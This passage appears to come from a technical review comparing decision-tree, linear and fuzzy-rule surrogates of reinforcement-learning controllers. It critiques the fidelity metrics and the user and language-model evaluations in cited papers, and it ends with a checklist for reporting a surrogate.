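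The cascading tree still worked on cart-pole after hardening because hardening leaves its weighted sums in place. This suggests that the ordinary soft tree failed there mainly because it lost its oblique borders, and that losing its softness mattered little. On the lander, both kinds of tree failed after hardening. Anyone who plans to show readers a hardened tree should therefore measure that version, since the soft tree's scores do not carry over to it.

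Ding and colleagues also checked whether the imitations recovered the teacher's splits. They could do this for the lander because its teacher can be written as a tree. On their measure of distance between split weights, two soft trees trained in the same way were 0.50 apart. They were 0.84 from the teacher, hardly closer than they were to random trees (0.92). Yet these trees agreed with the teacher's actions in 85% of states, so a soft tree can copy most of a controller's actions with quite different tests.

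### Fuzzy rules

A value can belong partly to a *fuzzy set*. The set's *membership function* gives each value a number from 0 (no membership) to 1 (full membership). For "the pole leans slightly right", the function might be a triangle that rises from 0 at an angle of 0 degrees to 1 at 3 degrees and falls back to 0 at 6 degrees. Another common choice is a bell curve, which never quite reaches 0.

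A fuzzy rule usually has several conditions. Its *firing strength* is the degree to which all of them hold, and most systems compute it by multiplying their membership degrees. If "the pole leans slightly right" holds to degree 0.8 and "the pole rotates fast to the left" holds to degree 0.5, a rule with both conditions fires with strength 0.4.

*Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes two main families of fuzzy systems. In a Mamdani system, the outputs are fuzzy sets too, such as "push gently", and a final step turns their combination into one number. In a TSK system, each rule outputs a number or a formula, and the action is the average of these outputs weighted by firing strength, so no final conversion is needed.

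The earlier pair of TSK rules, with an action of 0.7 for low x and −0.7 for high x, reproduces the teacher u = −0.7x exactly. At x = 0.3, for example, the low membership (1 − x)/2 is 0.35 and the high membership (1 + x)/2 is 0.65, so the action is 0.35 · 0.7 − 0.65 · 0.7 = −0.21.

With more variables, this construction needs one rule for every combination of "low" and "high". Eight variables need 256 rules, or 390,625 if each variable has five sets instead of two. People who write fuzzy controllers by hand therefore use few inputs. To follow a pipeline, the underwater robot in *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses 25 rules for each direction of control, which combine five sets for the error with five for its rate of change.

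Surrogates avoid the grid by placing a few rules where the data are. Suppose two rules have bell-shaped memberships centred at a and b, with the same width σⱼ for each variable j. The ratio of the second firing strength to the first is then

exp( Σ (bⱼ − aⱼ) · (sⱼ − mⱼ) / σⱼ² ),

where m is the midpoint between the centres. The exponent is a weighted sum of the state variables, so the second rule's share of the action is exactly the p(s) of an oblique soft split. The rules read as separate conditions on angle, speed and position, but together they draw a diagonal border.

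In *Particle Swarm Optimization for Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2017), Hein, Hentschel and colleagues used such rules to balance a pole with a continuous force. They trained the rules without a teacher and made half of them mirror images of the other half. With two rules, the formula above reduces their controller to a weighted sum of the four state variables, passed through a function that levels off at the extremes. Two rules were enough to balance the pole, but swinging it up from below took at least four.

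*Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Hein, Limmer and Runkler, 2020) compared several controllers on the same pole-balancing task, where a lower penalty is better. A controller with two fuzzy rules had a penalty of 2.72, almost the same as the 2.73 of a linear formula found by a search program. Using four or six rules lowered the penalty only to 2.69. A standard linear controller from control theory had a penalty of 3.01. A fuzzy controller's success at balancing a pole therefore does not show that the task needs fuzzy rules, and every such comparison should include a linear formula.

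### Two to six rules from a Q-network

In *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, Gevaert, Peck and Saeys (2022) fitted fuzzy rules to DQNs for cart-pole, mountain car and lunar lander, which all have discrete actions. Each rule holds a constant Q-value, or expected future reward, for every action. The controller averages these values across the rules, weighted by firing strength, and picks the action with the highest average.

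A clustering method first groups recorded states and network outputs, and each group becomes one rule with bell-shaped membership functions. The rules then control the system while the network labels the states the system reaches, much as in DAgger, and gradient descent adjusts the rules. A penalty pushes the importance of each condition towards zero. Afterwards the algorithm deletes conditions with an importance below 0.01 and merges fuzzy sets that are nearly the same.

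Two rules were enough for cart-pole and mountain car. The printed cart-pole rules depend almost entirely on the speed of the pole's tip, and the mountain car rules on the car's velocity alone. On the lander, four rules matched the network's reward in about half of the 50 runs, and six did so more consistently. Gevaert and colleagues left out the two inputs that record whether a leg touches the ground, because the algorithm could not handle inputs that are always either 0 or 1. They concede that the lander rules are no longer easy to summarise.

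The mountain car controller shows how easily one can misread blended rules:

| Rule | Value of pushing left | Value of no push | Value of pushing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left rule | 4.61 | 0.47 | −9.53 |
| Right rule | −0.42 | −0.50 | 2.62 |

The action depends on a weighted average of the rules' values, so the rule with less weight can decide it. If the left rule has a share w of the weight, pushing left has a value of 5.03w − 0.42 and pushing right has a value of 2.62 − 12.15w. Pushing left has the higher value when w exceeds 0.18. The car therefore still pushes left in states where the right rule has 80% of the weight, because the left rule gives pushing right a value of −9.53, which dominates the average. A reader has to calculate the average to find where the action changes.

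Gevaert and colleagues report the reward but not how often the rules agree with the network, so their evidence supports the rules more as replacements for the network than as explanations of it. For example, the cart-pole rules don't use the cart's velocity, but the penalty may have removed it from the rules, and the network might still use it.

They also tried to train the same small rule systems directly with DQN, but this failed on all three tasks, even with two or three times as many rules. According to *On-Policy Optimization of ANFIS Policies Using Proximal Policy Optimization*, Zander and colleagues matched ordinary DQN networks on cart-pole with a directly trained TSK system, but its rules also used learned features instead of angles and speeds. Hein and colleagues showed that training readable rules directly can work with another method, particle swarm search.

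### Sixteen fuzzy rules against sixteen leaves

The most direct comparison between fuzzy rules and CART with continuous actions appeared in March 2026 in *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules*. Araballi, Khan and Mohan (2026) trained a PPO network to land the simulated lunar lander by outputting one number for the main engine and one for the side engines. They recorded 5,000 of its states and actions, used 80% for fitting and 20% for testing, and repeated everything with five random seeds.

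Their fitting procedure has four steps:

1. Group the states into clusters with k-means, a method that assigns each state to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. Each cluster becomes a rule.
2. Give each rule a membership function for each of the eight state variables. The triangular version peaks at the cluster's centre c and reaches zero 1.5 standard deviations away, so the membership is max(0, 1 − |s − c| / (1.5σ)).
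3. Multiply the eight memberships to get the firing strength.
4. Fit a linear formula per engine for each rule, weighting each state by the rule's firing strength. They use ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large slopes.

The action is the TSK average of the formulas. The table adds the number of constants in each model, counted from the model's description. The last column gives the dynamic time warping distance between the surrogate's runs and the network's, which is reported only for some versions.

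| Surrogate | Constants | Matching actions | Mean squared error | Warped distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART, 16 leaves | 62 | 60.14% | 0.0074 | 1.32 |
| 16 fuzzy rules, triangular | 544 | 81.48% | 0.0053 | 1.05 |
| 16 fuzzy rules, bell-shaped | 544 | 81.38% | 0.0037 | 0.87 |
| 8 fuzzy rules, triangular | 272 | 95.83% | 0.0012 | |
| 4 fuzzy rules, triangular | 136 | 97.83% | 0.0007 | |
| Small neural network | 354 | 96.84% | 0.0016 | 0.55 |

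Araballi and colleagues emphasise that 16 fuzzy rules beat 16 leaves by 21 points, and they credit the lead to fuzzy interpolation. But a rule is much larger than a leaf. Each rule has 34 numbers: 8 centres, 8 widths and two formulas with 9 coefficients each. A tree with 16 leaves has 15 splits, each with a variable and a threshold, and two actions per leaf. The fuzzy system even has more constants than the small network used as the unreadable alternative.

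A tree with as many constants as the triangular system would have about 136 leaves. For a linear teacher with eight equally important variables, going from 16 leaves to 128 cuts the best tree's squared error by 45%. The same reduction would bring CART's error to about 0.004, below the triangular system's 0.0053. This rough estimate suggests that size could account for the whole gap in squared error.

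The four-rule result is much better evidence. A tree the same size as the four-rule system would have 34 leaves and, by the same estimate, an error of about 0.006, roughly nine times as large. Something in the fuzzy system clearly copies this network better than constant leaves do.

### The missing linear baseline

The small network was meant to show the highest fidelity a surrogate could reach, but a surrogate with four rules scored higher. Adding more rules made the surrogate worse. Araballi and colleagues conclude that the original network's strategy consists of a few dominant modes and that extra rules fit noise.

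A simpler possibility is that the network is nearly linear over the states it visits. With one cluster, the system is an ordinary linear regression with 18 coefficients. If that single formula also matched about 97% of the actions, there would be no modes to explain. They did not test the one-cluster case. Such a simple controller is conceivable, since Hellouin de Menibus trained one with a single linear formula per engine that landed about as well as a network. But the single formulas that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues fitted to their lander networks kept only 42% of the return.

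The fitting procedure might also explain why 16 rules did worse. Each rule has about 250 training states to fit 9 coefficients per engine, which is normally enough, but each state is weighted by its firing strength, a product of eight memberships. If each membership averages 0.5, the product is about 0.004, and all 250 states together weigh about as much as one fully weighted state. The ridge penalty can then flatten the slopes, which turns the formulas back into constants. With four rules, each formula has about four times as much data to offset the penalty. Bell-shaped memberships give larger firing strengths, and that version had a lower squared error, but its matching score was no higher. Refitting the rules with a much smaller penalty would show whether the penalty is the cause.

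### What counts as a matching action

The matching score depends on how close two actions must be to count as equal, and Araballi and colleagues do not state the tolerance. The tolerance matters because the score does not closely track the squared error. The two 16-rule systems match equally often, although one has a 30% lower error. The typical errors of the tree and the triangular system are fairly close, at 0.086 and 0.073 (the square roots of their mean squared errors) on a scale from −1 to 1. A different tolerance could shrink or widen the 21-point gap.

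The lander's engines make any fixed tolerance doubtful. The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page, which documents the simulator in the Gymnasium library, lists these settings:

- The main engine is off for any value below 0. At 0 it starts at 50% power, and it reaches full power at 1.
- The side engines are off between −0.5 and 0.5. Beyond that, they run at 50% to 100% power.

If the network outputs 0.02 for the main engine and the surrogate outputs −0.02, the outputs differ by only 0.04, but the network runs the engine at 51% power and the surrogate leaves it off. If they output 0.4 and −0.4 for the side engines, the difference is 0.8, but neither output fires an engine. A better test would convert both outputs to thrust before comparing them. The jump from 0 to 50% power also makes the lander a poor place to study smooth control, because even a smooth controller switches the main engine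 on abruptly.

The paper gives no return for any surrogate, so it does not show that the fuzzy rules land the craft. The nearest thing to a closed-loop test is the warped distance, which comes from runs that each surrogate controls. By that measure, the 16 rules were closer to the network than the tree was, and the small network was closer still.

### Slope or blending?

Replacing a CART tree with a TSK system turns the outputs into linear formulas and also softens the borders. One could separate the effects of these changes by testing two simplified versions of the fitted rules, which Araballi and colleagues did not do. The first version would use only the strongest rule in each state, which keeps the slopes but makes the borders hard. The second would keep the blending but replace each formula with a constant.

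One of their own measures offers a clue. *Fuzzy rule activation density* (FRAD) describes how concentrated the firing is on a few rules. It adds up the squares of the rules' shares of the total firing strength, where wᵢ is the strength of rule i:

FRAD(s) = Σ (wᵢ / Σ wⱼ)².

If one rule has all the weight, FRAD is 1. With two equally weighted rules it is 0.5, and with 16 it is 1/16. Araballi and colleagues prefer high values because a reader then has fewer rules to consider. FRAD averaged 0.814 for the 16 triangular rules and 0.723 for the bell-shaped ones.

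An average of 0.814 is about as concentrated as a 90:10 split between two rules, so one linear formula typically supplies most of the action. The four-rule system blended its rules the least, with the highest value at 0.863, and had the best fidelity. These results suggest that slopes account for most of the gain over CART, although only tests of the two simplified versions could confirm it.

*Interpretable Fuzzy Inference for UAV Target Tracking Using Bounding-Box Geometry* (2026) comes closer to testing the slopes on their own. It compares two fuzzy controllers that turn a drone towards a target. Their rules have the same conditions, but one controller has fuzzy outputs and the other has linear formulas. The controller with linear formulas had a lower error. However, part of the gain may come from fitting, because the formulas were fitted to data while the other controller's rules were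 designed by hand.

Selecting fuzzy rules for a high FRAD also works against the purpose of soft borders, because it favors abrupt transitions. A tree with hard borders always uses exactly one leaf, so it would score a perfect 1. The paper's worked example also contains a mistake. It reports a FRAD of 0.89 for a state in which two rules fire with strengths of about 0.7 and 0.28, but the formula gives 0.59. A value of 0.89 would require a split of about 94:6.

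### High coverage where no rule fires

A second measure, *fuzzy set coverage* (FSC), is meant to show whether the rules cover the states that occur. For each state variable, it takes the highest membership that any rule gives the current value, then averages these over the variables and the test states. The triangular system scored 0.933, and Araballi and colleagues take this as assurance that the surrogate does not extrapolate unsafely.

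High coverage does not guarantee that any rule applies, because the best rule for one variable may differ from the best rule for another. Suppose two rules over two variables have triangular memberships that reach zero at a distance of 1. Rule A is centred at (−1, −1) and rule B at (1, 1). In the state (−1, 1), the first variable fits rule A perfectly and the second fits rule B perfectly, so coverage is 1. But rule A fires with a strength of 1 · 0 = 0 and rule B with 0 · 1 = 0, so the weighted average becomes 0/0.

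Such gaps could be common with eight variables. If a cluster's states are spread evenly or in a bell curve, about 87% of them lie within 1.5 standard deviations of the centre in any one variable. If the six variables that describe position and motion vary independently, only 0.866⁶, or 42%, of the states lie within that range in all six. Neighbouring rules will cover some of the rest, but we cannot tell from FSC how many. Counting the test states in which the firing strengths add up to nearly zero would show directly how common the gaps are.

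With bell-shaped membership functions, some rule always fires, so 0/0 cannot arise in theory. But far from all the centres, the weights depend on ratios of tiny numbers, and the output is usually determined entirely by one rule, whose formula is extrapolated.

### Reading the printed rules

Araballi and colleagues print four of the 16 rules as examples and describe them as verifiable by experts. This one is for an "emergency correction":

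```
if x is about -0.76 and height is about 3.04
   and vertical speed is about 0.21:
       main engine = 0.41, side engines = -1.74
```

Each rule should output a formula with eight slopes and an intercept for each engine, but the printed version shows only one number per engine. These numbers are almost certainly the intercepts, because one of them, −1.74, lies outside the allowed range of −1 to 1, and the paper also treats intercepts as actions when it measures how varied the rules are. An intercept is the formula's output when every variable is zero, and this rule covers states far from that point. At a height of 3.04, for example, a slope of 0.5 on height would add 1.52 to the output.

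The paper also describes side-engine values of 0.71, −1.74 and −0.08 as "rightward" corrections, although their signs differ. In an older version of the simulator's source code, *lunar_lander.py*, a positive value pushes an upright lander to the right and a negative value pushes it to the left. As written, the emergency rule would therefore push a lander that is already far to the left even further left. The value of −0.08 does nothing, because the side engines are off in that range. Another rule sets the main engine to −0.37, which the paper describes as nearly shut off, but any negative value turns that engine off completely.

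Even the conditions are hard to interpret. The lander starts at a height of about 1.4, according to the formulas in the source code, and the Farama Foundation gives 2.5 as the upper limit for this variable. A rule for a height of 3.04 should therefore hardly ever apply. The heights may have been rescaled before the fitting. But if x was rescaled in the same way, zero would be the average position in the data rather than the landing pad, and "x is negative" would no longer mean that the lander is to the left of its target.

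A more useful printout would show each cluster centre converted back to the simulator's units, with the engine power that its formula gives there. It would also list the largest slopes to show how the thrust changes within the region.

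## Judging the surrogates as explanations

Fuzzy rules are easier to read when printed in physical units, but a surrogate's value depends on what the reader needs to do with it. A reader may want to trace an action, predict one, find what state change would alter an action, spot an unsafe rule, or pass the surrogate to a verification program. These tasks take different amounts of work with trees, linear formulas and fuzzy rules, and the answer that is easiest to get may be wrong about the network.

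### Five tasks on one small example

Suppose a network balances a pole by pushing the cart with a force of 0.4θ + 0.1ω newtons. The lean θ runs from −5 to 5 degrees and the rotation speed ω from −12 to 12 degrees per second, both positive to the right. Here are three surrogates:

```
Tree
  θ > 0  and ω > 0:     push  1.6
  θ > 0  and ω <= 0:    push  0.4
  θ <= 0 and ω > 0:     push -0.4
  θ <= 0 and ω <= 0:    push -1.6

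Linear rule
  in every state:       push  0.4θ + 0.1ω

Fuzzy rules
  leans right, rotates right:   push  3.2
  leans right, rotates left:    push  0.8
  leans left,  rotates right:   push -0.8
  leans left,  rotates left:    push -3.2
```

"Leans right" holds to degree (θ + 5)/10 and "rotates right" to degree (ω + 12)/24. The degree for "left" is one minus the degree for "right" in each case. The linear rule and the fuzzy rules both match the network exactly. CART grows this four-leaf tree if the states are evenly spread, and the tree explains 75% of the variance.

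The pole now leans 3 degrees to the right and rotates back to the left at 6 degrees per second.

| Question | Network, linear rule and fuzzy rules | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| What is the push? | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| What would it be if the pole stopped rotating? | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| At what lean would the push change direction? | 1.5 degrees | 0 degrees |
| What is the largest push in any state? | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Tracing the tree's action takes two comparisons, and exactly one leaf decides each case, as *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) points out. Computing the linear rule's action takes two multiplications and a sum. If there were more regions, the reader would first have to find the right one, which in ORCAID's rules means computing several weighted sums.

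The fuzzy rules take the most work. In the order printed, they fire with strengths of 0.2, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.15, so the push is 0.64 + 0.48 − 0.04 − 0.48 = 0.6. A reader who looks only at the strongest rule gets 0.8, but the result depends just as much on the two extreme rules, whose contributions of 0.64 and −0.48 largely cancel out.

A reader can see what would change the tree's action by finding the nearest boundary between leaves. Here, the push jumps to 1.6 as soon as the pole starts rotating right. Under the linear rule, each extra degree of lean adds 0.4 newtons, so the reader can work out the effect of any change. With the fuzzy rules, the reader has to recalculate the average, because this slope isn't visible in any single rule. Saulières calls this kind of answer a counterfactual explanation and notes that such methods are under-represented in work on reinforcement learning.

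The tree is most misleading in a safety check. If the cart's mounting can bear only 3 newtons, a reviewer who sees no push above 1.6 in the tree will approve the network, even though it pushes with 3.2 when lean and rotation are both at their limits. With the linear rule, the reviewer would find the problem at those limits. The fuzzy rules would at least show that an overload is possible, because their largest constant is 3.2 and an average of constants can reach but never exceed the largest one. If each rule held a formula instead of a constant, the reviewer would have to check its output wherever the rule has any weight.

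A verification program can handle even very large trees. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* shows that trees with linear leaves can be verified in linear time. Fuzzy rules are harder to verify because multiplying memberships and dividing by their sum generally gives a function that a solver for linear inequalities can't process.

The example favors the linear rule because the network is linear. If the network instead switched between two forces at a fixed angle of lean, the tree would represent it exactly and a single formula would be misleading.

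### Do fuzzy conditions read more naturally?

Part of the case for fuzzy rules is their wording. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (2025) objects that CART uses arbitrary thresholds such as "age < 45.7", while people tend to reason in gradual terms. Fuzzy sets can instead match a practitioner's own categories. The paper also acknowledges that sets fixed in advance may put the boundaries in the wrong places for the data.

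The sets in a fuzzy surrogate usually come from clusters of data, so "leans slightly right" means whatever the algorithm found, and nobody may have thought in those terms before. In a passage headed "The myth of interpretability", *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (2017) argues that fuzzy models built from data are no more readable than other models, and often less so. It also discusses what the user sees. Full membership functions overload the reader with technical detail, but words alone hide where each set begins and ends. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) likewise reports that interpretability is not an intrinsic property of fuzzy models, though many in the field take it for granted.

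### What studies with people have found

Most studies of trees use the number of leaves as a stand-in for readability. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) tested such measures by asking 69 people 98 questions about trees. The depth of the deepest leaf a person had to look up to answer the question mattered most. Cichocki cites the study as a reason to limit the number of leaves, which is fair, though its main result concerns depth. In an earlier paper, *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, the same group warned that leaf counts and similar measures do not match comprehensibility well.

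Piltaver and colleagues propose a weighted sum of the leaves' depths as a better measure. For a controller, a natural weight is the share of states that reach each leaf, which makes the sum the average path length. By that measure, a typical action should be easy to explain even with the 100-leaf power-grid tree of Dmitruka and Freivalds.

Silva and colleagues ran one of the two studies that tested controllers. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, they gave 15 people three cart-pole policies: a tree, a list of rules and a simplified neural network. Participants worked out each policy's action in five states, then rated how usable and interpretable the policy was. They rated the tree and the list higher than the network and finished faster with them, and all these differences were statistically significant. The paper doesn't report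 how many answers were right.

The network in that study had weights reduced to simple values and no activation functions, which makes its layers equivalent to a single linear formula. Participants were in effect comparing a tree with a linear formula drawn as a diagram. The result is therefore weak evidence that people find a tree's tests easier to understand than weighted sums. It fits earlier user studies, cited by Kohler and colleagues, in which people understood trees better than models based on equations, such as linear formulas and trees with oblique splits.

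*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* tested trees that are closer to the surrogates compared here, because they have short linear formulas in the leaves. Its 34 participants calculated a simulated car's acceleration and lane change from a tree, from the same tree written out as text, and from a neural network. They did this three times per model, giving six scored answers for each. They were more accurate with the tree than with the network. Both the tree and the text were faster to use than the network and got higher ratings. The study found no significant difference between the tree and the text.

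Two further results went against the paper's predictions that practice and context would improve understanding. Accuracy was highest on the first of the three attempts, possibly because people got tired or because the first questions were easier, and a picture of the traffic situation didn't help. The study included no tree with constant leaves, so it didn't measure how much harder a leaf is to understand when it contains a formula.

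Two studies of classifiers tested how well people can use trees and rules. In 2017, Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning questions about a diabetes model, which they answered using either an extracted tree or a list of rules. On one question, 91% answered correctly with the tree. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), students made predictions with five kinds of rule models. They took significantly longer with models from the two methods that do not favour small models. An ordered list joined by "else if" was also a little harder to use than unordered rules, probably because each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. Fuzzy rules depend on each other more strongly, since every rule that fires changes the effect of the others.

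None of these studies included fuzzy rules. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* describes a method for drawing fuzzy rules as a network of interactions, but nobody had tested it with users.

A more serious gap is that the studies test only how well people understand the surrogate they are shown. An explanation should also help people predict the network. In the pole example, a participant who answers 0.4 from the tree gets full marks, although the network pushes with 0.6. A better study would show people a surrogate, ask what the network will do in new states, and score their answers against the network's actions. The experiment in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* is a good starting point because it measured accuracy, response time and confidence for several formats, including oblique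 rules.

### Language models as judges

User studies are expensive, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues asked six language models to judge the surrogates instead. Each judge received a description of the task and the full text of two surrogates, but no information about how well they performed. It rated both from 1 to 5 on 15 questions, seven of them about explanations in general and eight about rules and regions, and then declared a winner. Scoring guides defined what a 1, a 3 and a 5 meant. These are the averages for ORCAID and CART:

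| Task | ORCAID | CART | Judges preferring ORCAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 4.5 | 1.9 | 100% |
| Mountain car | 4.3 | 2.1 | 100% |
| Swimmer | 4.3 | 1.8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 4.0 | 1.7 | 100% |
| Double pendulum | 3.9 | 1.6 | 100% |
| Lunar lander | 3.6 | 1.6 | 100% |
| Reacher | 3.1 | 2.8 | 100% |
| Hopper | 2.6 | 2.8 | 50% |
| Half-cheetah | 2.6 | 3.0 | 50% |

Against Cubist, ORCAID won every vote on eight tasks and half the votes on the hopper. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues discount the half-cheetah result because the tree earned much less reward than ORCAID there. The voters judged readability without seeing the rewards, so this difference is no reason to discount their judgement, although it matters when choosing a controller.

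The scores seem to add little information beyond the count of numbers in each model. ORCAID's scores put the tasks in almost the same order as the size of its best model, which ranges from 19 numbers on the inverted pendulum to 3,215 on half-cheetah. The judges may have seen slightly different versions, since the pendulum models they rated were smaller than the best ones. Several of the questions are about size, such as whether there are too many regions or too many parameters, so a small model gets credit for its size several times.

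The set-up may have favoured ORCAID. ORCAID was always "Model A", and the order of two options can sway a language model. The judges also rated both models in the same prompt, so each model's rating may have depended on how it compared with the other. CART scored 1.6 next to ORCAID's short double-pendulum rules and 3.0 next to its long half-cheetah rules, even though CART's best half-cheetah trees were the largest in the benchmark.

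The smoothness score for ORCAID's pendulum policy suggests that the judges did not work through the rules. They gave the policy 3.7 for how smoothly its actions change between neighbouring regions, and a 3 in the scoring guide means that the jumps are generally small. But the policy's torque jumps by more than half of the motor's range near the upright position.

The ratings therefore show which model looks better organised to a language model. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say that the ratings' agreement with human judgement remains to be tested. It would be more objective to ask the same language models for the action in 50 given states and count the correct answers. That would still measure what language models can work out, and they may do far more arithmetic than a person would attempt.

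### Measuring the work of reading

Kohler and colleagues use measurements rather than opinions. They treat the time a computer takes to calculate one action as a proxy for the work of tracing that calculation, and the size of the program in bytes as a proxy for the work of reading the whole policy.

Every surrogate is first *unfolded*, or rewritten as plain Python with every sum and comparison written out. Without this step, surrogates of the same type looked almost equally readable regardless of how many parameters they had, because the library code hid the differences.

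The interpretability ranking depended on the measure. Trees ranked above small neural networks on calculation time, because a tree uses only one path per action. A network could rank above a tree with a similar number of parameters on program size. Calculation time corresponds roughly to path length and program size to leaf count, so the two measures also reflect Piltaver and colleagues' finding that the work of answering one question differs from the work of reading the whole tree.

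As a check, Kohler and colleagues timed a verification program on 500 random questions per task. A useful question would be whether a lander close to the ground could ever push itself downwards. On four simulated robots, the networks that scored as more interpretable were also faster to verify. The team left trees out because verifying them requires different software, so the times would not be comparable.

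These measures take little computation and are repeatable, so they suit comparisons between thousands of surrogates. But a processor can multiply two decimals about as easily as it can compare them, while most people find multiplying harder. The measures also don't capture whether a tree's tests mean anything to people. Replacing "angle" and "speed" with two arbitrary mixtures of the sensor readings would leave the calculation time of a finished tree unchanged, but nobody could connect its tests to the machine.

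### Equal leaves, equal numbers or equal fidelity

A comparison between two forms of surrogate has to hold something constant, and which form does better can depend on what that is. Suppose a network sets a thruster to one of four power levels, 0, 1, 2 or 3, using only height out of the eight state variables, and each level covers a quarter of the height range. A split counts as two numbers, the variable and the threshold. A full linear formula has nine: eight slopes and a constant.

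| What is held equal | Tree with constant leaves | Tree with linear leaves | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions | 80% of variance explained | 95.6% | linear |
| About ten numbers | 100% (4 leaves, 10 numbers) | 93.8% (1 region, 9 numbers) | constant |
| At least 90% explained | 7 numbers (3 leaves) | 9 numbers (1 region) | constant |

The last result reverses in the formula's favor if the fitting method drops the seven unused variables, because the formula then needs only two numbers. It also reverses if the reader counts regions instead of numbers.

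Comparing surrogates with equal numbers of leaves or rules is fair only when they have the same form. Otherwise, it favours the form that uses more parameters in each region. In an extreme case, one set of 16 fuzzy rules contains 544 numbers, while a tree with 16 leaves contains 62. The difference is smaller among the lunar landing trees of Paleja and colleagues, where the tree with 8 leaves and one-variable formulas earned about as much as the one with 32 constant leaves. The first tree has a quarter as many leaves, but by their count it has 69 parameters against 157, a little under half as many.

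It is better to compare surrogates that contain the same number of numerical values, but this assumes that a threshold and a slope are equally hard to read. No study has measured how many tests are as hard for a person to follow as one multiplication. Until one does, it is best to report tests and coefficients separately, along with the average work needed to compute an action.

Comparing surrogates at equal fidelity makes sense when the application sets a requirement. If an engineer needs to predict the force to within 0.1 newtons in 95% of states, one can find the smallest surrogate of each form that achieves this. No readable surrogate may be that accurate, which a comparison at a fixed size might not reveal. For most explanations, it is best to first set a limit on how large a surrogate the reader can work through, then compare the fidelity each form reaches within it, since the reader's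 time is usually the scarcer resource. Plotting fidelity against size for every form lets others apply a different limit.

### Different trees, equal fidelity

Even after choosing a form and a size, one may get a different explanation by fitting again to new data. Suppose a network outputs x₁ + x₂, with both variables spread evenly between −1 and 1. Splitting on x₁ at 0 reduces the error exactly as much as splitting on x₂ at 0, so chance differences in the sample decide which comes first. With three leaves, CART might grow either of these trees:

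```
Tree A                           Tree B
  x1 <= 0:            -0.5         x2 <= 0:            -0.5
  x1 > 0, x2 <= 0:     0           x2 > 0, x1 <= 0:     0
  x1 > 0, x2 > 0:      1           x2 > 0, x1 > 0:      1
```

Trees A and B each explain 56.25% of the variance. Tree A suggests that x₂ has no effect on the network's output when x₁ is negative, and tree B suggests that x₁ has no effect when x₂ is negative. Both suggestions are false, because the network adds the two variables in every state. The trees also give different outputs in half of all states, which their fidelity scores alone would not show.

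With a fourth leaf, both trees divide the square into the same four quarters with the same outputs, so they are the same function even though their diagrams start with different variables. Comparing diagrams, for example by counting shared nodes, can therefore exaggerate instability. A more direct measure is to run all the refitted trees on the same states and see how far their actions differ. Comparing diagrams can also miss real differences. Cichocki's two 15-leaf pendulum trees looked alike, but only one kept the pole up.

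A split in the tree is weak evidence of what the network relies on, and the order of the splits is even weaker evidence. Refitting the tree shows which splits depend on chance in the sampling, but not which ones come from correlated variables. Improving fidelity cannot resolve that part of Rudin's objection.

Formulas and fuzzy rules need the same check. When variables are correlated, some of one variable's slope can shift to another between fits, and clusters can move when clustering starts from different centres. A fuzzy system can also produce nearly the same actions with differently placed rules, in which case the rules' names mean little.

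Statements about behaviour are safer because one can test them on the network itself. For example, to test whether the network pushes harder to the right as the pole leans further right, one can take a few hundred states, increase the rightward lean in each while holding everything else fixed, and count how often the push grows. The statement "the network checks the lean first" cannot be tested this way, and for an ordinary network it probably has no clear meaning. The surrogate's role is then to suggest which behavioural statements are worth testing.

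### A checklist for reporting a surrogate

- State whether the surrogate is meant to explain the network or replace it, and who is expected to read it.
- Describe the network: how it was trained, its return, its smoothness, and a histogram of its actions. Say whether the recorded actions include random exploration.
- Say which controller produced the training states, how many there were, and how they were weighted or disturbed.
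- Give the number of leaves or rules, the number of thresholds and coefficients, and the maximum and average path length. Explain how you counted.
- Report the error in the units of the action, and the explained variance on both the network's states and the surrogate's own. If you count matching actions, state the tolerance.
- Include a constant action and a single linear formula as baselines.
- List the error and the share of states for each leaf or rule, with the range of actions the network takes there.
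- Let the surrogate control the machine, with realistic delays and noise. Report its return and smoothness next to the network's, and the return of a random controller.
- Run these tests on the version that readers will see, after any hardening, clipping or rounding of coefficients.
- Show the results for every size you tried, and say how you chose the final one.
- Refit on at least ten fresh data sets. Report how far the resulting actions differ and which of the main splits recur.
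- Print thresholds and outputs in physical units. For formulas, add the output at a typical state in each region.
- For every claim about the network's behaviour, describe the test you ran on the network itself.
- If you call the surrogate interpretable, say who used it, for which task, and how often they were right. If nobody has tested it with people, say so.
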